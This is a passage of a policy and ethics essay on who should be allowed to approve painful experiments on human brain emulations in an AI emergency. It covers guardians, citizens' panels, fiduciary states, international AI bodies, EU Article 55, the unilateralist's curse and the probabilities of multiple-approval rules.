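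Offices for future generations have sometimes had more power, but they haven't always kept it. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could demand information about bills and take time to comment on them, which could delay them in practice. Nobody replaced the first commissioner when his term ended in 2006. Hungary created a similar post and in 2012 folded it into a general ombudsman's office. The Welsh commissioner, a post filled since 2016, mainly advises and reviews. Three cases are too few for a firm lesson, but a legislature can abolish an office it created if that office obstructs it, and the people the office represents can't vote against the legislators responsible.

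A guardian for emulations would need a veto, because frightened people can easily ignore advice. If one official holds a veto, a laboratory also cannot secure approval just by creating a million copies that will vote its way.

A guardian has no more right than a parent to consent for an adult who has refused. If a guardian could overrule an emulation's refusal, the laboratory could get around the refusal by asking the guardian instead. So the guardian should be able to block an experiment but not to consent to one, and should do what the emulation can't do from inside a laboratory's computer, such as checking the protocol and going to court.

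The guardian would also need to see what was happening. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an equivalent of child protection services, since someone could create, imprison and mistreat a digital mind entirely inside a private computer. The inspector could be a digital mind with full access to the machine, which would report any crime and then discard its other memories of the visit to protect the owner's privacy. That inspector might also need a guardian, since it would have memories erased after every inspection.

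### A citizens' panel

The philosopher Jonathan Birch would give questions that few people have studied to a citizens' panel, a small group of ordinary people who hear from experts and then discuss what to do. A referendum would instead ask millions of people for a quick answer. Birch developed the idea in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), mainly for cases in which nobody knows whether something can feel, such as an octopus, a patient who no longer responds, or an AI system. He explains in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* that we needn't first agree on whether the thing is sentient. If there is a realistic enough possibility that it is, it would be negligent not to consider precautions, and we should ask which ones are proportionate.

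The panel would apply four tests to each proposed precaution. It must be permissible in principle, meaning it doesn't violate values the panel won't give up. It must be adequate, meaning it reduces the risk to an acceptable level. It must be reasonably necessary, meaning it does no more harm than that reduction requires. And it must be consistent with how we treat comparable risks. Birch wrote about protecting possible subjects, but the tests can apply to emergency measures too. In a paper on pandemics, Birch used them to look back at the border and school closures of the COVID-19 years.

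The school closures are a useful comparison because much of the harm fell on children, who couldn't vote, while older people had the most to gain. Children at least had parents who could vote and serve on a panel, whereas many emulations would have nobody like that.

If a panel treats the 1,000 runs as a precaution against an AI catastrophe, the experiment has trouble with every test. On principle, many panels would rule out tormenting people who have refused. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is not adequate by itself if the risk is anywhere near the 10% a year that Christiano mentioned, though it might form part of an adequate package. The experiment isn't reasonably necessary if ten runs would do, or if developing AI a little more slowly would achieve as much. And it is consistent only if we would do the same to 1,000 unwilling humans on the same evidence.

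A panel might not be so strict. The legal scholar Adenitire admires Birch's book but worries that seeking agreement among people with very different moral views will lead to weak protection, because they can agree only on what the least demanding of them will accept. He is writing about animals, but the worry also applies to emulations, since some members of any panel would think software can't feel and others would think it can but doesn't matter much.

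A panel on emulations could include emulations as members, an improvement that Birch's other cases don't allow. A panel on octopuses, for example, has to guess what an octopus wants. Emulations on the panel could describe what a run is like and question the laboratory's scientists. But such a panel could still vote to hurt an emulation that had refused, and taking part in the discussion wouldn't give its members any right to do that.

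### The state as trustee

In *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016), the legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent offer a way to judge the government without counting votes. They compare a state's power to that of a trustee. Someone who manages an orphan's money has power that the orphan can't check, so the law lets her use it only on the orphan's behalf. A state has similar power over everyone within its reach, including foreigners and people who never voted for it. They conclude that a state may govern these people only in ways it could claim are on their behalf. It must not treat them as mere instruments or subject them to anyone's arbitrary will. They use this idea to explain why international law allows no exceptions to its bans on slavery and torture, since nobody can enslave or torture a person as that person's trustee.

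This would forbid both the 1,000 runs without consent and a law that made emulations the laboratory's property. The theory was written for humans, and a government could deny that emulations were persons. But the duty comes from having power over someone who can't escape it, and emulations fit that description better than almost any human does. Copying isn't a problem for the theory either, because each new run adds a person the state must look after without adding a vote.

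Seth Davis, another legal scholar, objected in *The False Promise of Fiduciary Government* (2014) that governments make poor trustees. A private trustee usually has known beneficiaries and a fairly clear aim, while a government serves millions of people whose interests conflict. The laboratory could build on this objection by arguing that a state acting as trustee for both the humans and the runs has to balance their interests, and that sometimes one beneficiary must lose so that others don't lose more.

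Trustees do have to choose between the interests of the people in their care. A guardian of two children may spend most of their money on the one who is ill, but she may not hire the healthy one out to a laboratory to pay for the treatment. Similarly, the state can tax emulations, limit how often they copy themselves, or keep a dangerous one off the internet, because it could defend those rules to an emulation as part of a system that protects emulations too. I can't see how it could defend the experiment to an emulation in the sixth hour of a run. If the state refused the experiment, it would still have a duty to protect its human residents from the catastrophe, and would have to look harder for another way to do it.

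## International bodies and rules requiring several approvals

A country can forbid the experiment only within its own borders. The laboratory could send Ruth's saved state to a more permissive country and start the 1,000 runs there the same afternoon. An international rule could prevent this. Another reason to decide internationally is that an AI catastrophe would threaten people everywhere, so no single country seems entitled to decide how much of the risk everyone else should bear.

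### Laboratories that can move

Padrell, Llorente and Amici (2021), in *Invasive Research on Non-Human Primates*, report that Western companies and researchers have already outsourced animal tests to China, or moved there themselves, because the legal standards are lower. One of their examples is the neuroscientist Nikos Logothetis, who worked at a Max Planck Institute in Germany. In 2014, secretly recorded videos of injured monkeys in his laboratory led to an official investigation. It cleared him, but the public pressure continued, and he left to help direct a new centre in Shanghai with room for about 6,000 primates.

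Some people conclude that stricter laws at home only drive research abroad. Padrell and colleagues compare this reasoning to cutting workers' protections so that factories won't leave, and call it a race to the bottom. They also point out that invasive research on primates lacks the common international rules that exist for research on humans. The threat to move research abroad is a better argument for adopting such rules than for keeping national laws weak.

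Emulation research would be easier to relocate than primate research, because an emulation is a file. A monkey laboratory needs buildings and animals, and most airlines now refuse to carry primates for invasive research.

However, while countries have different rules, someone can rescue an emulation by copying it to a safer country. If a single world authority decided wrongly, the emulation would have nowhere to go. Chomanski's argument that several competing institutions would protect emulations better than one central authority applies here. An international minimum, which every country must meet and any country may exceed, would deal with laboratories that move to avoid strict rules and still leave room for refuge. An international permission that stricter countries had to accept would be much harder to defend.

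### What makes a global body legitimate

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane asked when a body such as the World Trade Organization has the right to make rules and penalize those who break them. They thought the consent of states was too weak a test, because many governments don't represent their people and weak countries often have no realistic option to refuse. They also thought that requiring global democracy was too demanding, because nobody knows how to achieve it.

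Their own standard falls in between. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must not persist in violating basic human rights, and it must provide benefits that no feasible alternative would match. Its conduct must be roughly consistent with its procedures and declared goals. It must also release enough usable information for outsiders to hold it to account and dispute those goals.

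Because this standard protects *human* rights, a body might meet it while treating emulations as equipment. If the standard also covers emulations, a body that regularly approved painful experiments on unwilling emulations would lose its legitimacy.

The UN Security Council is the obvious candidate for a global authority because it can order every member state to act. A decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council could probably declare uncontrolled AI a threat to peace and order states to shut down laboratories. No other body could do that, so the Council does well on comparative benefit.

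The UN Security Council does badly on accountability. In October 2001 one of its committees put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected supporters of al-Qaeda, and states froze his assets. He didn't know the evidence against him and had no tribunal to appeal to. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's measures against him, partly because he had had no hearing, and the next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. An emulation would need that review before the run started. A lower EU court had earlier held in the same case that even the Security Council must respect peremptory norms such as the ban on torture. So if treaty bans on experiments without consent protect emulations, the Security Council probably couldn't set those bans aside.

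### The doctors' declaration

The World Medical Association is a federation of 117 national medical associations and has no power over states. In 1964 it wrote the Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of ethics for medical research. Under the latest revision, from October 2024, research's purpose of producing knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis (2025), in *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki*, read that paragraph of the Declaration as forbidding researchers to treat people merely as means to an end.

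The 2024 revision also added a paragraph on public health emergencies, which requires researchers to uphold the Declaration's principles even when people urgently need new knowledge and treatments. If the same rule applied to the 1,000 runs, the need to avert a catastrophe would not excuse researchers from those principles.

The Declaration of Helsinki may not apply to emulations. It covers medical research on human participants, including research on identifiable human data. An ethics board could decide that the emulation is Ruth's data, and the laboratory would then need only Ruth's consent.

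The Declaration is not law either, and its influence depends on other institutions. As Lindholm and colleagues describe, the EU's regulation on clinical trials refers to the Declaration's principles, and medical journals often require authors to comply with it. But in 2008, after years of argument about when researchers may give patients placebos, the FDA replaced the Declaration with a different standard.

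A professional association can fairly restrict what its members do, because doctors can agree to follow stricter rules than the law imposes, but they can't give themselves rights over their patients by voting. If the next revision of its rules allowed painful experiments in an AI emergency, the association would no longer forbid them, but the laboratory would still need permission from elsewhere.

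### What the new AI bodies may decide

The UN now has two bodies devoted to AI, and neither can approve or forbid an experiment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

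The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) says the Dialogue's chairs should then work towards "common understandings". The Center adds that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes agreement harder. States already disagree about human rights. The statements from the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, but EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement from the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries. States that disagree about this are unlikely to agree soon on the rights of emulations.

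Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced a separate dialogue with China on AI and a way for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government has announced any power to authorize research.

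Several writers want a stronger agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes Robinson's proposal that the UN convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, with the US and China negotiating a first version by 2028. The usual model for such an agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the IAEA's legitimacy as adequate because nearly all states have consented to it by treaty. But the IAEA depends on the Security Council for enforcement, and a permanent member can veto action against an ally.

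An agency could also certify countries instead of inspecting individual projects, an idea that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes to Trager and colleagues. This would help with laboratories that move between countries, because governments could forbid anyone to send an emulation's saved state, or the computers to run it, to a country without a certificate.

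The most detailed plan is the complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would create a coalition with an executive council that at first consisted of only the United States and China. Both would have to agree before the council took any new action, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body below it. The treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

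A moratorium like this might give emulations time to mature, and the agency enforcing it would have power over them. The draft bans computer clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors outside monitored facilities. The simplified 86-billion-neuron model mentioned earlier used 14,012 processors, so a laboratory could hardly run a human emulation in secret. Inspectors watching a run could stop it within minutes.

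But they would be watching for dangerous AI. The draft lets the technical body pause training when a system shows worrying capabilities or behaviour, but makes no provision for a system that is suffering. Inspectors can count processors as the IAEA's inspectors count centrifuges, but the count wouldn't show whether an emulation had agreed to take part in a run. The agency would also begin with only one democracy on its council. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that it reflects who has power over AI. That may be a good enough basis for a ban on building superintelligence, which needs both countries to work, but power over AI gives those countries no special standing to decide what happens to Ruth's emulation.

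### Animals and Article 55

The European Union already divides authority over subjects who can't consent. Its Directive 2010/63 forbids animal experiments that cause severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to be long-lasting and that nobody can relieve. It also forbids nearly all experiments on great apes. Article 55 lets a member state allow the severe procedures for "exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons". It also lets a member state allow research on great apes if no other species or method will do and the research is essential to preserve a species or to respond to an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease. The outbreak exception closely resembles the argument for harming emulated subjects to avert an AI catastrophe.

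The state first adopts a provisional measure. It must immediately inform the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the other member states, giving its reasons and evidence. The Commission has 30 days to put the matter before a committee of member states' representatives. The Commission must then either authorize the measure for a fixed period or require the state to revoke it.

No state had used the clause by 2021, according to *Brexit*, a paper on the laws that protect laboratory animals. Governments may not want to defend such an experiment in front of their neighbours, which would be a success for divided authority. Or the limit may be so vague that researchers rarely have to admit crossing it. *Guidance on the severity classification of scientific procedures involving fish* notes that the EU's expert group gave no examples of procedures above the limit, so a Norwegian working group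 had to suggest its own. The laboratory could use the same vagueness to argue that ten hours of distress isn't long-lasting, especially when it takes 36 seconds by the clock, or that restoring the saved state relieves it.

*Brexit* reports that Beauchamp and Morton raised the philosophical objection to Article 55 that a limit with an exception isn't a limit, and concluded that the Directive sets no "absolutely binding upper limit" on pain. They are right, but an exception that requires public reasons and a second decision is better than one that a government can make quietly.

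The order of the two decisions matters more for emulations than for apes. If a state wrongly allowed a two-year study of chimpanzees, the Commission could end it after a month or two. The 1,000 emulation runs would be over by then on a fast computer, so the second body would have to agree before the first run started.

Under Article 55, nobody represents the animal or asks for its consent. That may be tolerable for a chimpanzee, which can't understand a research protocol, but a working emulation can understand one. The procedure is a better model for the faulty early versions of an emulation, which might suffer without being able to answer questions. Even for them, a second authority can catch the first one's mistakes but can't consent on their behalf.

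The Directive would not protect emulations of any species. It applies to live animals and requires researchers to use other methods where they can. Padrell and colleagues list modelling and simulations among these methods. A laboratory that replaced its live mice with emulated ones would therefore be following the Directive.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits from England to hunt. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. Austin expected little harm, but rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate how, when several people can each take a step without the others, one overoptimistic person is enough for a bad step to happen.

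In their model, a project has a true value *V*, which is negative if the project does more harm than good. Each of *N* people estimates *V* with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one person wrongly goes ahead with a bad project is *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, a single person goes ahead 16% of the time, and at least one out of five does so 58% of the time. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish, because the highest of five estimates is likely to be too high.

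The unilateralist's curse strengthens the case for international rules. Bostrom and colleagues observe that deferring to national laws recreates the problem between nations, because the country with the most optimistic estimate is the most likely to allow the project. If each of 190 countries independently had a 1% chance of wrongly allowing a bad experiment, the chance that at least one would allow it would be about 85%.

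They suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence before deciding. They can set a higher bar for acting on their own estimates, because if everyone else has held back, the one person who wants to go ahead has probably made a mistake. Or they can let the group decide, for example by majority vote.

It isn't obvious who should be in the group. A vote among those who could carry out the project leaves out people who never acquired the means because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among laboratories with human emulations would exclude everyone who had refused to build them. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem and the alternative of a vote among everyone affected, but don't try to settle who should vote.

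### One approval, three or five

Suppose five independent bodies review the experiment, perhaps two national ethics boards, a court, a citizens' panel and an international agency. Each approves 70% of good studies and 10% of bad ones, meaning studies that wouldn't work or would cause more suffering than necessary. The last column assumes that nine out of ten proposals are bad.

| Approvals needed | Bad studies that pass | Good studies that pass | Share of approved studies that are bad |
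|---|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 99.8% | 79% |
| Two | 8% | 97% | 43% |
| Three | 0.9% | 84% | 8% |
| Four | 0.05% | 53% | 0.8% |
| Five | 0.001% | 17% | 0.05% |

If a proposal needs only one approval, most of the proposals that get approved are bad. A laboratory that can pick its own ethics board is in roughly this position.

Requiring all five approvals blocks almost every bad study, but also 83% of the good ones. The laboratory would object that each good study averts 8 million deaths in expectation, so unanimity loses an average of 6.7 million lives per good proposal. Requiring three approvals loses 1.3 million. In the five-person model of Bostrom and colleagues, a majority vote does nearly as well as someone who knows the project's true value. Three approvals would be a sensible rule for most research. Four would be easier to defend for painful research, where the people who suffer from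 a wrong approval don't gain from a right one.

Another weakness of unanimity is that it gives every member a veto. Bostrom and colleagues show that this is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since one overly pessimistic member can block a good project. They cite the Security Council, where some vetoes reflect national interests and others may reflect honest mistakes about the common good.

None of these rules can replace the emulation's consent, because five bodies that each have no right to overrule a refusal still have no such right when they agree. The bodies can judge the science and the number of runs, which protects a volunteer emulation from suffering that serves no purpose. An advocate with a veto on the emulation's behalf should not be one of the five, because a majority could then outvote the advocate.

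### When all five are afraid of the same thing

The very small numbers in the table come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the bodies make their mistakes independently. Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues say that majority voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. The five bodies' mistakes may not be independent, because their human members would all like to survive and would probably all rely on the laboratory's estimate.

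Suppose there is a 5% chance that a public scare leads all five bodies to approve whatever the laboratory proposes. The rest of the time, they judge independently and each wrongly approves a bad study 5.3% of the time. Each body still approves 10% of bad studies overall, so its individual record looks the same as before. But a bad study now gets all five approvals 5% of the time, which is 5,000 times the rate in the table. If only three approvals are needed, it passes 5.1% of the time instead of 0.9%.

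Replacing one of the five bodies with one that doesn't share the others' fear would help, but adding more frightened bodies wouldn't, because fifty would approve the study as readily as five. Even if the replacement wrongly approved 10% of bad studies, the chance of all five approving a bad study would drop from 5% to 0.5%. This is a strong practical reason to include emulations, or people whose job is to represent them.

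Using inspectors from rival governments protects emulated subjects less than it seems to. The American and Chinese inspectors in the draft treaty would each be quick to notice cheating by the other side, but they would have little reason to look for cruelty to the subjects, since both countries would benefit from the results.

Relying on a shared source of information is as harmful as sharing a fear. If all five bodies start from the laboratory's figure, they will tend to repeat any mistake in it, so at least one of them needs the staff and money to produce its own figure.

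### The cost of waiting

Reviews take time, and if the danger is real, delay could lead to deaths. Suppose the catastrophe would kill everyone, and the 0.1 percentage points of risk that the experiment removes would otherwise be spread evenly over ten years. Each month of delay then adds about 67,000 expected deaths. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned more generally that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it.

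The figure of 67,000 holds only if the experiment works, and the five bodies are supposed to find out whether it does. If only one proposal in ten is good, the expected loss falls to 6,700 lives a month, which is still a lot. But with stakes this large, almost any pause looks indefensible, even a weekend off for the laboratory's staff, which by the laboratory's arithmetic would mean about 4,400 lives lost.

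Much of the delay is avoidable. Five two-month reviews take ten months if done one after another, but only two if done at the same time. They can also begin while the laboratory is still preparing the experiment. Reviewers learned some of this during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Adapting research ethics for global health crises* (Lukaševičienė and Gefenas, 2026) examined 81 sets of guidelines from 2020 to 2022, which recommended online meetings, faster procedures and smaller quorums while keeping reviews rigorous. This was hard in practice, and the article notes concerns about lighter scrutiny, overworked committees and inconsistent decisions between countries. It also describes a dispute between scholars who wanted to relax some ethical standards during the emergency and others who thought this would damage public trust. The World Medical Association's 2024 revision upheld the standards.

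Scientists have sometimes chosen to delay risky research. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium lasted well under a year, ending when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975. Waiting was easier for them than for the laboratory, because no catastrophe was approaching that their research might have prevented.

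In emergencies, both Article 55 and the draft AI treaty let one authority act at once and seek approval later. Under the treaty, the head of the technical body could change certain limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This works well when the later decision can undo the earlier one. Nobody can undo ten hours of torment, so an emergency power over emulations should only allow someone to stop a run. One inspector, or a technician who had seen something wrong, could pause a run immediately, but starting it would still require the full number of approvals.

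That rule would let one mistaken person halt a good experiment. It would also protect people like Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues discuss him as a difficulty for their view, because most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought he shouldn't leak them. A laboratory that disagreed with its technician could ask the five bodies to let the paused run continue, provided the emulation was still willing.
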